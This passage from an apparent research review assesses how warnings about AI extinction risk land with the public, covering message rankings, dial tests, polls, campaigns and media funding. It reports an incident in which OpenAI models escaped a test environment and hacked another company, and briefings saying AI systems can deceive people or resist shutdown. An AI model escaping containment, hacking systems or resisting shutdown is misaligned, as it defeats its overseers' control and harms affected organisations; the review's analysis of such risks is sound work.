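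### Three explanations for last place

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they become defensive and cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate anything that grows exponentially, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic. And they engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of any of these effects for AI.

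The theory that people avoid thinking about death does not fit their own ranking well. In their focus groups, people who discussed children kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, these stories should have done so too. Many parents would reject the possible defence that someone else's death is less threatening than one's own. Weapons of mass destruction, another theme that involves death, came third. In the randomised experiments, people who read about extinction generally became somewhat more concerned, whereas the theory predicts that they would dismiss the warning.

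The point about exponential growth is more plausible. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, while a person who expects it to grow by its original size each year will predict that it is only six times as large. This may help explain why the public expects slower progress than Anthropic's employees do. But nobody measured how well the respondents understood growth, so we can't tell from the ranking whether it affected their choices. A simple test would be to teach a random half of respondents about doubling before showing them the messages.

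Lack of personal reference is the explanation that fits best, since most people have a job or know a child. But people over 65 were among the respondents most drawn to messages about jobs, though many of them have retired. They may have been thinking of their adult children, in which case "personal" covers a lot. People without children also ranked the children theme second.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment in which readers found stories about AI risk less vivid when they featured one identifiable victim than when they featured groups of people. The difference in vividness appeared to account for the difference in how concerned readers were. This result seems to contradict the "identifiable victim effect", the tendency to respond more strongly to one person than to many, although the post presents it as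 support for earlier research on that effect.

### Making a distant risk feel close

If extinction ranks low because it feels remote, communicators might try to make it feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tested this approach on two other risks. They built a program that helps people write a story about themselves living through a future event. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances. The program uses the answers to write an opening, which the participant continues for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, it suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

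In the first experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, such as one about scientists who cured a girl's cancer with a new therapy. The other used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

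The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the people who wrote about the risk scored above each comparison group. An effect of 0.54 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 71st percentile, and an effect of 0.16 to about the 56th.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
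| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

The program made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes to policy much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes somewhat, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs.

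The two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The first used only two questions. One was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about a future waiting list gives people little reason to change their answer. The second used seven questions, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who cut satellite security. Better questions could therefore explain part of the gap. Ashkinaze and colleagues found little evidence for several other explanations, but they acknowledge that they did not vary how settled people's opinions were.

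Some participants became so absorbed in their own troubles that they forgot the policy. This problem accounted for one in eight of the substantive complaints about the first experiment. In the second, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Campaigners who present extinction through the lives of individual people could run into both problems.

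It is unclear whether AI is more like satellites or science funding. Constant news coverage should make opinions on AI more settled, but Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on it in three years, which suggests many people are still making up their minds. Extinction is also harder to turn into a personal story than a lost satellite signal, because the story has to end when the narrator dies. With satellites, participants could imagine paying in cash and finding their way home without a map. A story about gradually losing control at work or in government might be easier to write.

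### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

A ranking tests each message alone, but a speaker can build up to a frightening claim. Engagious, a research firm that tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups, tested this approach in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one order of argument worked with all four groups.

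The script began with problems people already know about, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It moved on to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. It then turned to the future, when people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, or AI might threaten humanity by itself. It ended with specific proposals, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

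In the first round, the middle of the script instead cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to persuade listeners that catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is some of the most direct evidence on how people react when a company leader warns about AI, but it does not show why conservatives were unconvinced. They may have distrusted these three men in particular, or company leaders in general, or they may have wanted evidence instead of opinions.

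Before the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident, which it says had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Listeners who had treated the future dangers as scaremongering now found them believable. Disbelief is a simpler explanation than fear of death for the low rank of existential risk, since a short message about extinction makes an extraordinary claim with little room for evidence.

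The comparison between the two rounds cannot isolate the effect of any one change, however, because Engagious made several at once. It also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, because users did not think it had made them dumber, and replaced it with a claim that AI is dehumanising. It added a line admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes, or the news between July and late August, might have made the script more persuasive. The firm's summary does not report testing the arguments in another order, so the only evidence that this order is best is that it worked. The summary also omits the size of the groups, the dial scores and who paid for the research.

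The line about Hollywood prompted participants to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy, which is a reasonable concern if a speaker offers nothing else. But this script paired the films with a recent event, and the films gave listeners a familiar way to picture it.

In the first round, Engagious found that participants supported all six of its proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general because they were wary of bureaucracy, but they grudgingly accepted particular rules. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals were more likely to doubt that the rules would work, and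 one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

Support that does not depend on fear of extinction is encouraging for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy. They hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to laws requiring safety tests, independent audits and liability, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, much as the 1963 test-ban treaty addressed fallout but did not stop nuclear arsenals from growing. Campaigners would then still need to persuade people of a larger danger.

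Dial tests of AI messages have also taken place in Britain. *UK Compass* reports that the strongest of five policy messages covered who is responsible, what choice they are making, what is at stake and what should be done. By that standard, a warning only that AI could kill everyone is incomplete, because it leaves out who is responsible and what should be done.

### Five quotations without names

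The focus groups knew that the warnings came from Musk, Altman and Amodei, so their reactions to the words are hard to separate from their reactions to the men. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, who read five quotations in random order without learning who had said them. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which commissioned the survey and had already campaigned against "preemption", a proposal to stop states from making their own AI laws.

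| Speaker | What the quotation claimed | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI developers must use moral judgment and respect life | 60% | – |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life greatly through faster scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | The US must remove red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% | 21% |
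| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be our best invention, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

The Pope's statement is the hardest to reject, because few people think that engineers should ignore right and wrong, so its support doesn't show that Americans want to hear about morality. The response to Hawley's is more informative, because his statement makes a harsh accusation and more people still agreed with it than with any of the three favourable quotations. The five quotations also differ in length, style and subject, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The institute chose all five, and none mentions extinction.

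Andreessen's statement divided respondents almost evenly with his name removed, which shows that people can dislike a message without knowing that a rich investor wrote it. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe its promises of longer lives and abundant food or see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the anonymous test doesn't measure how people respond when they know the speaker, as they nearly always do in politics. A statement by the Pope might gain support among Catholics once they knew its source, and Hawley's would probably lose support among Democrats.

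### Why a theme can come last and still persuade

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, so it can turn a small preference into a large difference in scores. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for an AI law by eight percentage points, one about children by seven and one about extinction by six. If everyone noticed the differences, the extinction message would lose every comparison with the other two. A campaigner who saw only the ranking would drop it, even though it works nearly as well as the jobs message.

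People evidently care about both jobs and human control of AI, even though more of them pick jobs when they have to choose one. Questions that do not force a choice show much smaller differences. In Seismic's survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI in various polls, including Seismic's. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), protecting workers and keeping AI under human control were about equally popular as priorities for the government.

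Wording also matters. Toscano and Stone asked whether AI companies should face major financial penalties for various harms. About 70% of voters said yes if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% said yes if a system "going rogue" shut down a power plant. Only 43% said yes if a system gave a student incorrect help with studying, so respondents did not approve of every penalty. Messages about children ranked well above those about existential risk, but a specific loss-of-control accident drew almost the same response as a teenager's suicide. The power plant example may be a good way to begin explaining an extinction scenario, although it is not one itself.

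Real messages can also combine themes. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reported for CNN on parents who wondered whether AI might end humanity before their children grew up. A speaker at a school meeting can raise that fear without classifying it under either children or existential risk, as someone has to in a MaxDiff survey.

### Why a ranking does not measure action

Trippenbach and colleagues chose their themes to find out what would mobilise people, but nobody in the survey signed a petition or called a representative. Their focus groups also give a reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who picks the message about jobs as the most compelling may therefore respond by retraining instead of taking political action.

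Campaigns also depend on a few people who do a lot, whereas a ranking counts everyone's preference equally. If a campaign shows two messages to a million people each, and the first appeals to 400,000 of them and the second to 50,000, the first would win almost any ranking. But if one in 10,000 of the people who like the first message writes to a representative, it produces 40 letters. If one in 100 of the people who like the second writes, it produces 500.

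The second message is plausible. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, including themselves, to act. They regard such people as unusual, probably rightly. But a movement needs unusual people as its first few thousand volunteers, and may need a different message when it seeks the support of half the country.

The Institute for Family Studies came a little closer to measuring action, with a randomised experiment on voting. Toscano and Stone told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate held a particular position on AI, then asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for companies over harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states but not elsewhere.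 Toscano and Stone advise readers to treat what people say about switching votes cautiously, because in an election voters have to weigh AI against taxes, abortion and other issues.

A campaign could measure real action at little extra expense. It could divide its mailing list at random, send one half an email about jobs and the other half an email about extinction, and count how many people in each half call their representative. People on a mailing list are more interested than the general public, so the campaign would also need to repeat the comparison with advertisements shown to strangers.

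## Campaigns, books and incidents

The best-known warnings about existential risk reached everyone at once, which left no comparison group for measuring their effects. The evidence is mostly signatures, book sales, internet searches and polls that happened to be running at the time. It suggests that several famous warnings changed less than their organisers hoped, but it cannot show why so many Americans were worried by the autumn of 2026.

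### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* reports that more than 30,000 experts signed, but no leading company paused.

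The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023 to show politicians and the press that serious experts feared extinction from AI. The statement proposed no policy, so the heads of AI companies could sign it without promising anything. Trippenbach and colleagues think it drew more public and media attention than any similar effort up to late 2025.

The attention did not make the public more worried for long. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again in November, six months after the second statement, the figure was 43%. A survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put it at 36% in late 2024. The first poll came after the pause letter, so it can't show whether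 the letter raised concern, but any increase faded.

The one-sentence statement has been more useful to campaigners as a credential, and a poll of the public would not measure that kind of influence. *Today might be my last birthday*, an essay by an advocate who wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, lists the statement among the things that make it much easier to get people's attention.

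### A scenario and a book

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI companies that automate their own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The scenario is long and technical, so it suits the general public less well than policymakers and people who already follow AI. Trippenbach and colleagues say it gained short-term media attention, which does not automatically lead to public action. They again blame people's poor grasp of exponential growth, but did not question any readers.

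That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a much wider audience. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everybody, so governments must stop its development everywhere. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they were so blunt because their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the public is sick of messages softened by focus groups and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case clearly. Trippenbach and colleagues give the opposite advice and want campaigners to talk about jobs and children.

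A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reported that the book had been an instant bestseller. Its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. This shows that the book reached people, but it doesn't show that the book persuaded them. A bestseller can sell mainly to readers who already agree, as most of the audience at the authors' Harvard event did, and displaying a book in Congress does not necessarily change any votes.

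Eight months after the book came out, few voters treated AI as a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely to make AI a top issue, at roughly 7% compared with about 5% of everyone else.

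### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that very few people searched online for "AI extinction" during the publicity over the pause letter, the one-sentence statement or the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out about three weeks later, so it cannot have started the rise.

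People search without being prompted by a pollster, but search data miss a lot. Someone who has read a long article about extinction may feel no need to look it up, or may search for "superintelligence" or "Geoffrey Hinton" instead. Tools that track searches tend to show interest as a share of the highest peak, so one large spike can make everything before it look flat.

A parent who reads that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide may well wonder whether that is legal and search for the rules, whereas a reader who has just learned that AI might kill everyone has no such obvious question about the law. The search data therefore support the idea that a specific, recent harm makes people curious about regulation. They are weaker evidence that warnings about extinction had no effect, and they end before the events of 2026.

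### The campaigns of 2026

In March 2026, many organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. They included trade unions, parents' groups, Christian organisations and groups that campaign on existential risk, such as ControlAI and PauseAI. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition in support of the declaration, mentions extinction only briefly and gives more space to spying, addicted children, energy bills and billionaires. Ekō, which runs online petitions, hopes to make this the largest public campaign on AI in history and to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives. Even if it succeeds, policymakers will not be able to tell from the signatures which of these concerns persuaded people to sign.

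MIRI put extinction at the centre of its own campaign in November. Its website, *Do not accept* (2026), imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Under these terms, visitors have accepted that AI is already escaping its makers' control, that companies keep breaking their safety promises, and that all this "will very likely kill everyone". They can then sign a refusal. The campaign also includes a short film, which MIRI plans to show in cinemas.

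Some people who share MIRI's fears doubt that the film will work. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the film never defines superintelligence, so viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. rcc's more serious complaint is that the film makes viewers feel bad about human extinction, as they already did, without explaining why AI would cause it. Another commenter thought the film was fine, because many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of killer AI. The focus groups disbelieved warnings until they heard about a real incident, which suggests that rcc has a point. The website describes that incident, but only some viewers will visit it.

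Another November campaign, the MisAnthropic Statement, targeted only Anthropic. Its signatories accuse the company of using talk of safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it races to build AI that can improve itself. They published the statement shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, which suggests that they wanted investors to read it. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, reports that they include AI ethicists, safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want AI developed faster. Dellinger thinks they could all sign because the statement is so vague. They agree on what is wrong with Anthropic but can hardly agree on what should replace it, since some want to halt AI and others want to speed it up.

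### Why so many people were worried by autumn 2026

By the end of September 2026, almost three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. It is hard to say how much of this concern was new. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and a POLITICO poll from mid-September 2026 in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. Jain's figure, from between those two polls, was 27%. Different wording is a much more likely explanation for these gaps than fear halving over the winter and then more than doubling.

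A question whose wording stayed the same is a better guide to how opinion changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Any explanation for the increase has to account for this difference. One obvious possibility is President Trump, who said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax. But the overall figure had dropped to 36% in late 2024, so concern among conservatives may have fallen and then risen again.

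Four causes are plausible, and they overlapped in time. The dates below come mainly from SmarterArticles, Fortune (2026), and Quinnipiac University (2026), which tracked expectations about jobs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February–March | Opposition to data centres becomes the majority view |
| March | 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025 |
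| July | OpenAI's models leave their test environment |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, calls for slower progress, and the heads of rival companies agree |
| 13–15 September | Pollsters question people for POLITICO |

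Concerns about jobs and data centres had turned people against AI before most of them were thinking about extinction. Axios reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of the year amid local resistance. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the backlash was starting to turn violent by April. *Fortune* argues that the backlash explains why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, there was no such backlash for his warning to build on. But when another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026, just as opinion on data centres was turning, he caused far less alarm than Coxon, so either the backlash needed more time or something else had to happen first.

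The other factor may have been the incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. At first it seems to have alarmed insiders more than the public. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon afterwards that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied, and most members of Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. But Fortune reported that it frightened researchers inside the companies, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Washington as "already rattled" by it when Coxon resigned. So the incident may have affected the public mostly through the people it alarmed first.

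Company leaders and staff had been issuing warnings for years, and the odds they gave in September were not especially new. In a 2022 survey that *Fortune* cites, machine learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure was similar, though it covered only the next ten years. The audience had changed, however, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that researchers routinely calculate such odds. It also mattered that Hubinger still worked for the company and was agreeing with a critic who had just left. About half of POLITICO's respondents thought the AI leaders issuing warnings were sincere, more than the leaders' low trust ratings would suggest. The other half had some reason to suspect marketing, since Anthropic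 had hinted at lethal risk in a July commercial, according to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026).

The causes are hard to separate partly because each may have strengthened the others. Suppose the incident alone would have raised the share of the public who were worried by 2 percentage points, and the warnings alone by another 2, but together they raised it by 12 because the incident made the warnings believable. Without either one, the rise would have been 10 points smaller. Each cause then seems to account for most of the rise, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

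To separate the causes, researchers would need to find people exposed to one but not the others. Data centres come closest to allowing this, because only some towns face one, and a pollster could check whether fear of extinction rose faster in those towns. The incident and the warnings were national news, so the same method would not work for them. Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who had not would be misleading, because those who follow AI news were probably more worried already.

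The coverage also revived the distraction hypothesis. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argued that the press's obsession with doomsday misdirects attention from a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies meant to protect the public. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle this, because they tested readers rather than editors. But the stories that the extinction coverage replaced might not have been about regulators.

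SmarterArticles makes a different complaint, that "nothing happened" after all the warnings and people who said they feared extinction carried on using chatbots. Jain's poll does show a gap between belief and action, but the article's evidence about September is poor. Its main example of inaction is a London march of about 300 people, which was the largest protest specifically about AI safety up to that point but took place in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. It also notes that AI was missing from a Gallup list of 16 national worries, but respondents could choose only from that list. The bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September is likewise poor evidence that the alarm led to action, because they had announced it five days before Coxon's resignation.

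### Talking to voters and legislators

People who discuss AI risk face to face can at least find out how the other person understands them. In 2026, a canvasser for a candidate with an AI safety platform was surprised by how readily voters accepted that people could lose control of AI. A year earlier, the canvasser would have expected voters to dismiss AI as a word predictor or a financial bubble.

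Other campaigners doubted that the canvasser and the voters meant the same thing. To someone whose employer has just installed AI, losing control of it may simply mean that the boss controls it. One sceptic compared the canvasser to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships. The canvasser replied that both groups could still campaign for better telescopes. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, though the canvasser admitted that it could break down if a complete halt to AI caused a recession and set people who fear for their jobs against people who fear extinction. A few conversations cannot show how common any of these views are, especially since people are often polite to strangers on the doorstep.

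ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, has a much longer record of direct contact. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026 for members of the British and devolved parliaments and their staff. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement. According to its first sentence, leading scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Staff and MPs who saw the statement early warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Over 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026, and more than 125 by July, as Fortune reported.

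The warning about the word "extinction" was wrong for this audience. In a briefing, unlike with a one-line message in a ranking, listeners can ask questions and get answers on the spot. García Martínez says many lawmakers were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive people or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed them to. Information did seem to help here, as the deficit model would predict, but it was not enough by itself. One parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez now brings up practical steps much earlier.

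It is less clear how much the signatures mean. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker could accept it without thinking extinction likely. The statement also asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, which a lawmaker might support out of concern about fraud or deepfakes. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were also probably more interested than those who ignored the invitation. As of May 2026, 93 of the supporters were in the UK Parliament, about half of them in the House of Commons, so around 7% of MPs had signed.

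García Martínez reports that support grew steadily until about 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed and then accelerated, because supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Growth through personal contacts could well follow this pattern. But García Martínez also names two outside causes that could have produced it, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

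ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Debates and hearings are better evidence of influence than signatures, because legislators have to set aside parliamentary time for them. British lawmakers have also tried to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A ban would be much harder to achieve than a debate, because the government would have to accept its drawbacks.

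### What *The Day After* changed

Campaigners often have *The Day After* in mind when they hope that a film will communicate AI risk more effectively than years of briefings have. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast this drama about a nuclear attack and its effects on a Kansas town. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). The audience included 46% of all homes with a television, and 62% of those with a set on at the time.

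David Craig, a television producer and professor, argues in a book that the film helped end the Cold War (WGBH, 2023). Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a success in drawing attention to an issue and mobilising the public. They think the film worked where warnings about AI fail because people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

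For *Before and after the day after*, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* aired, some before the film and some after. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or defence. The researchers also checked messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, though many people had expected the film to damage his arms policies. Because the interviews all took place on one evening, other news is very unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but the interviews would have missed an effect that took weeks to develop.

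Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how salient nuclear war was to people and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They disputed the impression that opinion polls had given of the film, and Trippenbach and colleagues rely on their study. The polls and the study could both be right, because a film can make people think more about nuclear war without changing what they want done about it. In another study, students who had seen the film became more negative about nuclear weapons, but most similar research did not find this, and none of this evidence shows that the film mobilised the public.

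If *The Day After* did change policy, it probably did so through Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" (Mental Floss). Military History Now (2023) credits the film with helping to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union, but gives equal weight to other events of that autumn, including a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders mistook for preparations for an attack. The article also says Reagan had secretly wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along, in which case the film can hardly have converted him. He concluded in his diary entry that nuclear war must never happen and that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent", but he had believed in deterrence before he saw the film.

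## Journalism, courses and citizens' panels

Campaigners judge a message by whether it wins support. Many other people who explain AI to the public, including journalists, teachers and the organisers of citizens' panels, say they want people to understand the subject and make up their own minds. That goal is close to how the National Academies define success.

Reporters and teachers mostly communicate one way and, in line with the deficit model, assume that the public lacks information. In citizens' panels, communication goes both ways, because members of the public question experts and then tell officials what they think. The organisers assume that officials and experts also have something to learn about what other people value. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, argue that decisions about AI at work and in communities should include everyone, "not just the privileged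 few". Better information alone would not satisfy them, because well-informed people can still be excluded from those decisions.

### Paying for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, trains journalists and places them in other organisations' newsrooms. Its fellowship consists of ten weeks of training, a week-long meeting near San Francisco and nine months at a news organisation, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. Earlier fellows went to organisations including *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Tarbell pays fellows $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 if they have at least five years' experience. It also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

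On the charity funding site Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* gives two reasons for the programme. The first is that too few reporters cover AI, so they miss slower developments such as research findings and Chinese policy. The second is that many journalists doubt that AI could transform or endanger society within 20 years, and Tarbell thinks a key reason is that few have studied the evidence closely. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Pulitzer Center, which runs a similar network for reporters, wants to correct a "knowledge imbalance" about AI in journalism, especially in local news.

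Tarbell and the Pulitzer Center thus apply the deficit model to journalists. The model is more plausible for journalists than for the public, because a reporter who covers five subjects has little time to read research on any of them. But some journalists have read the evidence and remain sceptical, and a course that treated their doubts as ignorance would be teaching them what to conclude.

Journalism can reach people who would never look for information about AI, but the number of fellows or stories doesn't show whether readers understand AI any better. To test whether its fellowship improves reporting, Tarbell could draw lots among applicants it rates about equally. A year later, independent readers could compare the accuracy of AI stories by those who won a place and those who did not.

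### Whether donors steer the coverage

The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's donors. Several worry about existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Tarbell's publication, *Transformer*, which promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* to stay independent of its funders.

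In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI said its subpoenas were an attempt to intimidate them. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the author and that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, had helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then added a note about the connection.

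Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a strict firewall separates donors from reporting and that the host newsrooms control every assignment. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the story instead of answering it. Tani notes that fellows have also written favourably about AI and critically about Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is hostile to the programme, but it mentions coverage of cheating, bias and data centres' energy use, so the fellows' work has not been only about existential risk.

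OpenAI objected to the story's funding rather than its reporting, so the dispute is poor evidence that donors distorted the story. NBC should still have told readers about the connection from the start. A firewall also doesn't remove donors' subtler influence over how much AI is covered. A foundation that pays for nine months of reporting on AI gets more stories about AI, even if it never sees a draft. Tarbell wants the press to treat AI with at least as much urgency as other "societal-scale challenges", and more coverage could make people think about AI more, whatever each story says.

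AI companies give money to newsrooms too. Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, although Facebook's owner later ended most of its arrangements. More recently, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (Axios, July 2026) reported new OpenAI support for the American Journalism Project, which helps nonprofit local newsrooms. Those newsrooms have used OpenAI's support to build tools for tasks such as translation and fundraising. Tarbell, by contrast, pays for stories about AI itself, so it has more opportunity to influence what readers learn about the subject.

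Tani suggests that editors be cautious about using reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, especially when trust in the media is so low. His employer, Semafor, briefly took on a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work. But an editor who refuses them may end up with no AI reporter at all. A better safeguard would be to name the donors on every story and find donors who disagree with one another. Independent judges may be scarce. An expert on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to comment on the fellowship to Tani because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

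### A course, a picture library and a scientific review

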